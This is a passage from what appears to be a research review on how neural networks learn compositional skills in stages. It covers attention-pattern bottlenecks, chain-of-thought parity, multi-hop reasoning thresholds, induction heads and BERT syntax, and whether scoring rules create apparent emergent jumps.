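Sparse parity has no simpler part that a network could learn first, so this progress doesn't come from an earlier step. Internal changes during a plateau are therefore evidence of staging only if researchers can show that the network has learned the result of an earlier step. Barak and colleagues also found a case where a deeper network learned a parity almost perfectly with joint training, while layer-wise training did no better than chance. So joint training can succeed even when the lower layers have nothing useful to learn on their own.

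### Supplying the attention pattern

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention mixes information from different positions in the input, and a small feed-forward network then processes the mixture at each position. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position takes from the others. A layer can have several attention heads, each with its own pattern.

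In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to add neighbouring numbers. The input is a list of 16 numbers, each from 1 to 16. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbours, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. For example, a list that begins 5, 9, 14 gives an output that begins 5, 14, 6. Each training step used 256 new lists. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the relevant numbers was already rising. The loss then dropped suddenly.

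Gopalani and Hu changed the attention pattern to test whether it caused the delay. Multiplying the weights on the relevant positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying them by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. When they froze the attention weights and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input symbols) from a fully trained model and trained the remaining parts from scratch, the plateau disappeared. It remained when they supplied the trained feed-forward network instead. The slow part was therefore finding the relevant positions, even with the next step already in place, and the next step was learned quickly once the positions were known.

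During the plateau, the model already copied the first number correctly. In a separate test on adding numbers of up to four digits, it learned early to predict the leading digit of the total, which is 0 or 1. Both are easy parts of the output, and unlike the column sums in school addition, neither is needed to work out the rest of the answer. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) had earlier described a similar plateau in a BERT model that filled in missing entries of a matrix. The model first copied its input, then began to predict the missing entries as its attention heads developed patterns suited to the task.

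Baherwani and colleagues studied a task with several such searches at once. The input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits is the parity of three of them. A 16 × 16 matrix, fixed throughout a training run, has one row per output showing which inputs matter. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads. Its loss fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus, and each drop came from learning one row of the matrix. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads changed from almost uniform attention to the pattern for a single row.

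Models trained with different seeds learned the rows in different orders, which suggests that learning one row didn't depend on having learned another. Each row requires its own search among 560 possible triples, so a transformer can also show a sudden drop from a single hard search, without stages across depth. Extra layers gave no significant benefit, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve the task within 10,000 steps.

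Baherwani and colleagues then added a bonus to the attention scores of the relevant inputs, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The effect was largest in a harder version with eight relevant inputs per output, where the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus but finished in under 1,000 with it.

The task's difficulty depended on the number of input bits and the share of them that affected each output. With 8 bits, the model learned every version of the task. With 16, the task was hardest when about half the bits affected each output. With 32, the model learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all 32.

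The number of candidate sets explains part of this. Among 16 bits there are 560 sets of three, 12,870 sets of eight and only one set of sixteen. But 32 bits contain 496 pairs, fewer than the 560 triples among 16 bits, so the length of the input must also matter in some other way. The version in which all inputs matter has the largest possible leap, yet it was among the easiest, probably because attention starts out nearly uniform and so already covers the right inputs.

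A second task kept the pattern simple and varied the length of the input. It used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Each example followed one of 256 rules, and a four-layer transformer had to infer the rule from earlier rows. Every increase in row length multiplied the length of the plateau, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues added the correct three-cell window to the attention scores, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length.

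They also applied the rule several times between visible rows, which adds hidden intermediate rows. In most settings this didn't lengthen the plateau, so the number of steps in the computation did not delay the first progress. The number of steps may still have affected later learning, because extra layers helped with 64 rules, each applied four times.

### Supplying the intermediate answers

A correct attention pattern determines which positions a network draws on, but doesn't supply the intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki (2024) supplied those results in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Their one-layer transformer did this by running repeatedly on its own output.

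Kim and Suzuki trained a model to compute the parity of 8, 16 or 32 relevant bits among 64, using a fixed set of 100,000 examples. For 32 relevant bits, multiplying in pairs, level by level, takes 31 products, including the final answer. When the model trained only on the final answer, it stayed at chance for all 350 passes through the data. It solved the task when they supplied labels for every product and used teacher forcing, which gave the model the correct earlier products while it learned each later one.

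The intermediate labels make the search much smaller. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, but each product in the chain has at most 4,371 candidate pairs. Kim and Suzuki prove that, for large inputs, slightly more than d² examples and a single gradient step are enough with teacher forcing. They also prove that gradient-based training can need many more steps without the intermediate labels, although this lower bound allows for worst-case errors in the gradient. About d examples contain enough information to identify the relevant bits, since Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can find them from that many.

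The error on the final answer stayed at chance until the intermediate products were almost all correct, and then it fell rapidly. This delay can arise without staged learning, because teacher forcing allows the model to learn all the products side by side and the final answer depends on all 31 of them. If each product were independently wrong 10% of the time, the final answer would be right 50.05% of the time. If each were wrong 1% of the time, it would be right 77% of the time.

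Without teacher forcing, errors in early products spread to later ones, and training on the same labels eventually became unstable. Kim and Suzuki fixed this with a filter that blocked each level of products until the level below gave informative results. The loss then fell in visible stages, but the filter determined their order.

Training data often contains easier questions instead of labelled steps. Wang, Nichani and colleagues analysed this case in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025). In their example, a model is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and it must work out which day John plays. To do so, it must have learned in training that a quarterback plays football. In their formal task, a network starts with one of N items and follows 2k lookup tables in turn. Half of the tables appear in the input,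 and the network must learn the other half.

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound for statistical query learners, a standard model of gradient descent. By the usual translation into sample sizes, a learner that sees only questions with the full number of steps needs either a number of examples or a computing time that is exponential in k, even though about kN log N examples would contain enough information. With a curriculum of one-step questions, then two-step questions, then four-step ones and so on, about k⁴N⁶ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

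Training on a mixture of easy and hard questions gives the same guarantee, and the layers still learn in order. Every gradient step updates the attention weights of all layers, but while one layer's attention is still uniform, its output carries no signal, so the layers above it receive essentially no gradient. Each gradient step therefore trains one more layer. The proof shows staged learning under joint updates, but in a simplified transformer with some weights fixed and a separate output for each number of steps.

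Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer on the four-step task. It failed when trained only on four-step questions, but learned the task from a mix of 100,000 one-, two- and four-step examples. Ren and colleagues note that access to intermediate results also provides the clean signal their layer-by-layer argument needs.

### Adding more steps

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how the amount of training data needed grows with the number of steps. They invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", that link each person to others. The training text stated all of these facts and included questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", which takes two hops, meaning two lookups in a row. A 12-layer GPT-2 model, starting from random weights, had to answer immediately,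 without writing out the person in between.

The table shows accuracy on new questions, averaged over three seeds. Guessing gives about 1%. Some cells are empty because there are too few possible questions.

| Questions in training | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | | 100% | 4.0% |
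| 1 million | | | 6.3% |
| 2 million | | | 100% |

The ability appears suddenly as the training set grows, at a threshold size that is about ten times larger for each additional hop. The thresholds are approximate because Yao and colleagues tested sizes that were far apart, and only one size, 20,000, for two hops. They also fixed the number of training steps in advance. Models with more data learned in fewer steps, so some of the smaller training sets might have been enough with longer training.

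Each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20, while the share needed for training falls from 50% for two hops to 25% for three and 12.5% for four. The number of training questions needed therefore grows tenfold with each hop. The model generalises, but it makes poor use of the compositional structure. The training text states every fact, so a learner that could chain them would need no more questions for four hops than for two.

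To find out why the model needed so many four-hop questions, Yao and colleagues restricted the first two hops to a single relation each. The model then needed only 20,000 questions. They conclude that the number of questions needed depends on the number of combinations of relations, not on the number of facts to combine. The test doesn't separate the two completely, because a model can memorise two fixed hops as one.

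Training on easier questions first sharply lowered the threshold. Yao and colleagues trained a model on 32,000 two-hop questions, then added 100,000 three-hop questions and 100,000 four-hop questions in turn. The model reached 100% accuracy on four-hop questions with 232,000 training questions in total, instead of 2 million. When they mixed the same questions together from the start and trained for the same number of steps, accuracy was only 3.7%. On a smaller data set, however, mixing roughly halved the threshold.

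Mixing failed here, whereas Wang and colleagues proved that it works when the model in effect gets the answer at every number of steps for each input. That is more help than a random mixture of separate questions provides.

The curriculum result is strong evidence that learning earlier steps can make later ones easier to learn, but it doesn't show that ordinary training goes through those steps in order. Yao and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing the model's hidden activity with activity from a question that had a different person at one intermediate hop. In the finished four-hop model, the first layer handled the first hop and deeper layers handled later ones. When they repeated the test during training without a curriculum, the lookups for the first three hops all appeared at around step 17,000, whereas with the curriculum they appeared one after another. The checkpoints were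 1,000 steps apart, so the test could have missed a short sequence in the ordinary run.

Accuracy can also jump as the network gets deeper. Yao and colleagues used a smaller set of 250 people and 10 relations, with enough questions for a 12-layer model to succeed. On three-hop questions, accuracy was 13% with two layers, 55% with three and 100% with four. On four-hop questions, it was 38% with three layers and 83% with four.

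A model can be smaller if it writes out the intermediate steps. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives constructions for answering k-hop questions about N entities and R relations. In one construction without written steps, embedding length grows as R^k log N. With written steps, it grows only as R log N + k. For 10 relations and four hops, log N is multiplied by 10,000 without written steps and by 10 with them. These lengths are sufficient but haven't been proven necessary, though the paper's experiments with 2,048 entities also favour written steps.

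Beyond the minimum depth, larger models did not need noticeably less data. On the smaller set, GPT-2 versions with up to 770 million parameters needed as many questions as the smallest version, 20,000 for three hops and 80,000 for four. On the larger set, starting from a GPT-2 model already trained on ordinary text did not lower the thresholds of 200,000 questions for three hops and 2 million for four.

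## Observation: single skills followed through language model training

Ordinary text doesn't specify the intermediate steps in learning a skill, so researchers looking for staged learning in a language model pick a skill the trained model has, identify a component of it, and use saved checkpoints to find when each appeared. If learning was staged, the component should appear first, and preventing it from forming should delay or prevent the later skill. Checkpoints can establish the order, but showing that the skill depends on the component requires intervening during training, which few studies do.

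### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied the best-known case, a mechanism for continuing repeated text, in 34 transformers. When a model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", the second time it reads "Durs" it can look for the first occurrence and predict that "ley" will follow again. A single attention head in an ordinary transformer can't do this, because it chooses positions by comparing the current token with what earlier positions contain. The position it needs contains "ley", which doesn't match "Durs". Two heads in different layers can do it together.

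1. A previous-token head in a lower layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "ley" now also holds a record of "Durs".
2. An induction head in a higher layer searches for a position whose record matches the current token, and raises the probability of the token it finds there.

The second step uses the output of the first, so this is a small compositional function. It works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

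Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from a longer context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the average loss fell faster for a while, leaving a visible bump in the loss curve. Models with only one layer showed none of these changes.

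Two things that happen together need not depend on each other, so the researchers also tested the link by changing the architecture. Each position in a transformer has a key, a list of numbers that helps determine how strongly attention heads draw on that position. In the modified models, each key mixed the position's own key with the previous position's key, in proportions that training could adjust. This left the models with almost nothing to learn for the first step. One-layer models then developed the ability to use long contexts, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual.

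A staged account predicts that supplying the first step will make the improvement start earlier, as it did here. The evidence is strongest for small models, where the modification made the most difference. Even with the first step available, the improvement wasn't immediate, which shows that the second step takes time to learn.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit more finely, into five computations. In a lower layer, the previous-token head has to attend to the previous token and copy it. In a higher layer, the induction head has to read the right information, match it with the current token and copy the result to the output. The study fixed some of these computations during training to see how the others developed, and attributed the sudden change to three interacting groups of computations. Such interaction can cause a jump even if the parts aren't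 learned in a strict order. A half-formed previous-token head helps little with copying until a half-formed induction head can read its output, and vice versa, so progress in one speeds up the other.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested what the first step provides by itself. They took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The best matching score of any later head, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. In the ordinary training run, 12 of the 128 heads reached scores above 0.8. The previous-token information therefore slightly improved matching in some later heads, but nearly all of their matching ability still had to develop through training.

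### What the circuit needs in order to form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per sequence). They found that induction heads begin to form after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

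training steps, where B is the batch size and C is the context size. Multiplying by B × C gives the number of training tokens.

| Batch size | Context size | Steps until onset | Tokens until onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | About 10,200 | 21 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | About 1,300 | 170 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 (as in Pythia) | About 390 | 820 million |

Predicted and observed onsets had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

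In the table, the same circuit appears after 21 million tokens in one setting and 820 million in another, which shows why an onset in training time isn't a data threshold. With larger batches, the circuit appears after fewer steps but more total text, so these onsets partly reflect how many updates gradient descent needs.

Whether the circuit forms also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text and varied two properties: how often a token repeats an earlier one in the same context, and how often the repeated token is followed by the same token as before. From a boundary fitted to their results, they estimated that if 10% of tokens are repeats, the same token has to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% are repeats, it has to follow about 89% of the time. In training on real text,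 no induction heads formed within a billion tokens when the context was 16 tokens or shorter.

This resembles the theory's condition that the labels must carry a signal about the intermediate step. Here the signal comes from repetition, and a model trained on text with too little repetition may never form the circuit in a practical amount of training. Aoyama and colleagues varied only the share of real text passages that contained repeated pairs. More repetition made the heads form faster once they had started, but had no significant effect on when they started.

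A longer context can also delay the circuit. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a minimal artificial task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context quadruples the time. In real text, the heads emerged after fewer training steps when contexts were longer. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with another artificial task by noting that a longer context makes the right position harder to find, but in real text it also provides more tokens per step and more repeated pairs.

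### Testing whether other skills depend on copying

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, because long contexts became useful just as the heads formed. In small models without feed-forward networks, removing the heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, they had only correlations, based on 15 checkpoints per model. They acknowledged that a more general change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the other improvements.

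Şahin and colleagues intervened during training instead. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but for one they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context. This excluded 32% of all tokens and removed most of the reward for copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued 94% of repeated random sequences and the modified model only 13%. A third model, with the same number of tokens excluded at random, also scored 94%, so the drop didn't come from having fewer tokens to learn from.

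Şahin and colleagues then tested the first two models on 34 tasks that require more than copying. For example, after five pairs of countries and capitals, the model has to name the capital of another country. In some tasks the right answer can appear among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that ruled this out. At the end of training, the modified model averaged 22% on that version and the ordinary one 15%. Both began to improve at about the same time, although induction heads never formed suddenly in the modified model.

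So this form of in-context learning doesn't need the sudden change, even though it develops early in the same training runs. The comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens had suggested otherwise because it mostly measured copying. When Şahin and colleagues included only tokens that copying can't predict, the sudden rise disappeared in the ordinary model too.

The intervention didn't remove every possible component. One head in the modified model still rose gradually to a matching score above 0.8, and other skills may use previous-token heads without copying. The main results come from one seed for each type of training. Two more seeds and two larger models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

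### Syntax in BERT

An intervention during training gave evidence that a language model's grammatical ability depends on internal structure that tracks grammatical relations. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. They measured this structure by how well the heads' strongest links between words matched a grammatical analysis of the sentence. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which tests whether a model scores the grammatical sentence in a pair higher than the ungrammatical one.

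In all three seeds, the attention structure appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply shortly after the structure appeared, while the loss was still falling.

Chen and colleagues tested dependence by adding a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words. In other runs, they rewarded such attention or removed the penalty after 3,000 steps. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The researchers trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, before testing it on those tasks.

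| Attention structure | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |

When the structure was constantly suppressed, neither it nor grammatical ability had a clear onset. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammatical skills, but their results support a weaker claim. The suppressed models still scored 17 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing on BLiMP, compared with 24 points for ordinary models. They had evidently found another way to handle much of the grammar, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty also did general damage, as the higher loss and lower GLUE score show, so part of the fall on BLiMP may be unrelated to the missing structure.

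Rewarding the structure sped up its formation and lowered the loss early on, but the final models were worse at predicting words and no better at grammar. Suppressing it with a penalty allowed a different strategy to develop, which caused its own sudden improvement at around 6,000 steps. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty well before that point, the usual structure then formed somewhat sooner than in ordinary training. When they removed it too late, the structure never rose suddenly. A component can therefore compete with other useful strategies as well as support later skills.

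The study also explains why removing a component from a finished model is weaker evidence than preventing it from forming. The network may have learned a skill without the component and come to rely on it later, or it may fail after the removal only because later layers receive unfamiliar input. The same limitations apply when Olsson and colleagues remove induction heads. Their architectural change comes closer to testing staged learning because it acts during training.

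### Scattered onsets in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues followed four simple skills through the checkpoints of Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. The skills were finishing a string of digits that had already appeared in full, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence about two people. They tested each skill with a single prompt and defined its onset as the first checkpoint at which the right token was the model's most likely answer.

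Models learned the skill abruptly, but at very different points in training depending on the seed, even when size and task were the same. Some small models never learned to copy the digits, while all ten models at 160 and 410 million parameters did.

Because larger models learned the skills earlier on average, comparing models at a single training step can make it look as if a skill requires a certain model size. Suppose a large model learns a skill at step 10,000 and a small one at step 60,000. At step 30,000, only the large model would have the skill, but by step 100,000 both would. Comparing them at either step would not show that both learned the skill suddenly, or why the small one took longer.

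To find out what was missing before an onset, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint with the skill to the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded which positions each attention head attended to. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint and replaced its attention patterns with the recorded ones. Everything else, including the information each head carried from the positions it attended to, still came from the earlier checkpoint. They tested the heads one at a time, selected the 16 for which the replacement most raised the probability of the right answer, and then replaced the patterns of those 16 together.

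This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The rest of the earlier model could therefore already produce the answer once its heads attended to the right positions, so attention was the bottleneck just before the onset. This agrees with the experiments on artificial tasks, where supplying the right attention pattern removed the plateau.

This does not prove staged learning, for two reasons. First, an attention pattern can contain part of the answer. In the sentence about two people, one head shifted its attention from the wrong name to the right one, so a model that receives this pattern no longer has to compute which name is right. Second, the test provides little evidence about the order in which the patterns formed. For the digit-copying prompt, the replaced patterns included a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern, the same two steps as in the induction circuit.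 Both had been nearly uniform at the earlier checkpoint. After the first 512 steps, Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart, so one pattern could have formed well before the other without any checkpoint showing it.

Different prompts for the same copying task also had different onsets, so Baherwani and colleagues analysed each prompt separately. In the 410-million-parameter models, two copying prompts shared on average about 6 of their 16 most important heads, far more than expected by chance. The researchers suggest that a model may learn the shared mechanism at one point in training and learn when to apply it at another.

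The timing of induction heads fits this idea. According to a formula from Aoyama and colleagues, these heads should begin to form in Pythia after about 390 steps. Baherwani and colleagues trained new 160-million-parameter models with the Pythia recipe on different text, and none could solve the digit-copying prompt after 5,000 steps. The basic induction circuit was probably in place long before the models could use it on this prompt.

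Some models in the same set of runs were first trained on artificial data, either strings of matched brackets or patterns from cellular automata. These models learned to complete a repeated word earlier than models trained only on text, even after counting the extra tokens. The artificial data had no consistent effect on numbered lists. This is preliminary evidence that an earlier task can prepare a model for a later one, since there were only four seeds and the runs differed widely. The results also don't identify which component carried over.

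### An implicit curriculum

The studies above each follow a few skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a general order in which models learn skills. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks. One simple task turns "run" into "running", another changes letters to capitals, and the composite of the two turns "run" into "RUNNING". They hypothesized that models learn composite tasks no earlier than their components, and that the order of learning is similar across models.

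The models learned the skills in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, word forms such as plurals, translation, and a long tail of harder tasks. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint with at least 80% accuracy. By this standard, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, where 1 means an identical order. When they instead used a fraction of each model's own best score, the average was about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can reach such a relative standard without being able to do the task.

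Of 76 composite cases, 54 (71%) followed the predicted order. In 19, the composite task came before one of its components, and in three it came before both. Those three all involved finding a first letter. The separate first-letter task used whole sentences as input, while the composites used single words, so the supposed component may have been harder than the step the composite needed.

Even if models always learned the components before the composite tasks, this would not show that the composites depended on them. A composite can come last simply because every step has to be right, as with the final answer in Kim and Suzuki's parity task. If a model learns two skills independently and has 80% accuracy on each, its accuracy on the composite is 64%, and it reaches 80% only when accuracy on both skills is about 89%. Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies describe how they built the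 tasks, not how the models solve them.

Ties also count in favour of the hypothesis, and widely spaced checkpoints make ties more likely. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model over up to a trillion tokens. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion would be 50 billion apart. Either interval is much longer than the transition in which induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first public checkpoint of OLMo, a related family of open models, comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to observe that transition.

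Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity could predict how it learned a composite task. For each task, they averaged the activity at the last position of prompts the model answered correctly. They then predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks with similar activity. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation over training, depending on the model. One model's predicted curve for translating from French and capitalising the result was off by less than two percentage points on average.

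Much of this success came from using other composite tasks to make the predictions. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks, the average error rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points. Composite tasks therefore share something that their components don't capture, which Liu and colleagues call a composition bottleneck. This could be the difficulty of combining two steps, but it could also be that some of the tasks are closely related, such as translating and then converting to capital letters, and translating and then converting to small letters.

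The method needs correct answers to compute the activity for the held-out task, so it can't forecast when a model will gain a skill it doesn't yet have. It reconstructs a learning curve from a model that can already do the task at least some of the time.

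## Observation: sudden gains between models, and what the measurement adds

The idea that language models gain abilities suddenly came mainly from comparisons of finished models of different sizes. Each model has one test score, which depends on the scoring rule, the number of test questions and the training method as well as the model's ability. Researchers need to know how much of a jump between two models came from the measurement before asking whether staged learning caused it.

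### The first reports

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered the early examples of sudden gains in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance, in a way that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted. Their main examples came from published results for five model families: GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples in its prompt but gets no further training.

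The table shows the scale at which some of these abilities appeared. In the last two rows, the ability is doing better by writing out intermediate steps.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
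| MMLU (exam questions on 57 topics) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chain of thought on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Written steps in eight-digit addition, after training on them | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

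The Word in Context test shows how hard it was to interpret a model's failure. When GPT-3 scored at chance, its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded at a larger scale without that change.

The last row is the closest to a test of staging. Models with 40 million parameters or more did better at eight-digit addition when their training included the intermediate results. Supplying the steps also helped in Kim and Suzuki's parity experiment, but this doesn't show that a model trained only on final answers would discover the steps in order.

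Wei and colleagues had no general explanation for the jumps. They suggested that a task with many sequential steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers. The number of layers would then limit what a network can compute in one pass, which is separate from how much data it needs to learn each step.

They also recognised that scoring could hide early progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, they found that the loss on the right answers already fell with model size among small models whose scores were still close to chance.

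### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers with all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

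Raising the accuracy on each part of an answer from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three errors per answer but raises the score by only 11 percentage points, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and raises the score by 55 points.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) bases its argument on this effect. In the paper's model, the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters, N, for example as (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants. The probability of getting one token right is e^(−loss), and the probability of getting L tokens right is that probability raised to the power L. When L is large, the probability of getting all L tokens right stays near zero and then climbs steeply as N grows, although the loss has no threshold. The expected number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − e^(−loss)), changes much more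 gradually.

A small test makes the flat part look even flatter. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score exactly zero on a test of 100 questions nine times in ten. Seeing at least one right answer with 95% probability takes about 3,000 questions. PassUntil, a method proposed by Hu and colleagues, instead samples answers to each question until one is right, which takes 1,000 attempts on average at this success rate. This sampling measures how likely the model is to produce the right answer. A test that accepts only the model's most likely answer can still show a jump, because the model scores nothing on a question until the right answer becomes more likely than any wrong one.

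Multiple-choice tests have the same kind of threshold. If a question has two options and the probability a model assigns to the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

This threshold can't produce a jump in the average grade by itself, because different questions can cross it at different model sizes. If the crossings are spread evenly over a thousandfold range of sizes, about a third of them happen in each tenfold increase. The average jumps only if many questions cross at nearly the same size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

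### Tests on language models and vision networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump at the largest model. When they instead counted the tokens that had to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as their explanation predicts.

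The BIG-Bench analysis had to rely mostly on published scores. It first used an emergence score, which divides the total rise by the typical change from one model to the next. Successive models scoring 25%, 26%, 25%, 26% and 60% give an emergence score of 35, while a steady climb from 25% to 61% in equal steps gives 4. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a separate list of cases that Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% used one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade.

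This concentration is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Comparing two scores for the same model on the same task avoids this problem. LaMDA's jumps on several tasks under the multiple-choice grade disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in vision networks, where researchers had not reported any. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but counting only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff made the larger networks seem to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images. In another experiment, transformers classified handwritten characters with steadily increasing accuracy, but the curve became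 sharp when the score required several characters in a row to be right.

The vision experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't show that metrics created all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some of those jumps may be real, for instance if a task needs several separately learned skills at once. They also warn that a search over enough combinations of task, metric and model family will turn up some jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which gives about 88,000 combinations. That is fewer than the million they estimate, but still enough to produce some jumps by chance.

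### What a smoother score leaves unexplained

The GPT-3 scores for three-digit addition allow a rough check of how much the scoring rule explains. In the model of Schaeffer and colleagues, the negative logarithm of accuracy equals the loss per token times the number of tokens in the answer, so it should follow the same power law as the loss. GPT-3 got 8% of the sums right with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion, which gives negative logarithms of 2.53 and 0.22. A power law through these two points falls as N^(−0.93), where N is the number of parameters. It predicts an accuracy of about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, consistent with the observed scores of less than 1%. A single smooth power law can therefore account for the reported jump.

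But this power law is very steep. The average loss of the Pythia models fell only as N^(−0.083), so the loss on sums must have fallen much faster than the loss on ordinary text. The power law also can't hold for small models. For a three-digit answer, it gives a loss of 2.3 per digit at about 4 billion parameters, which is the loss from guessing digits at random. Unless smaller models did worse than random guessing, their loss must have fallen more slowly than the power law predicts, so the curve has a bend even under a continuous metric. This estimate uses very few data points and assumes independent errors, but it suggests that the scoring rule exaggerated a real change in the rate of improvement.

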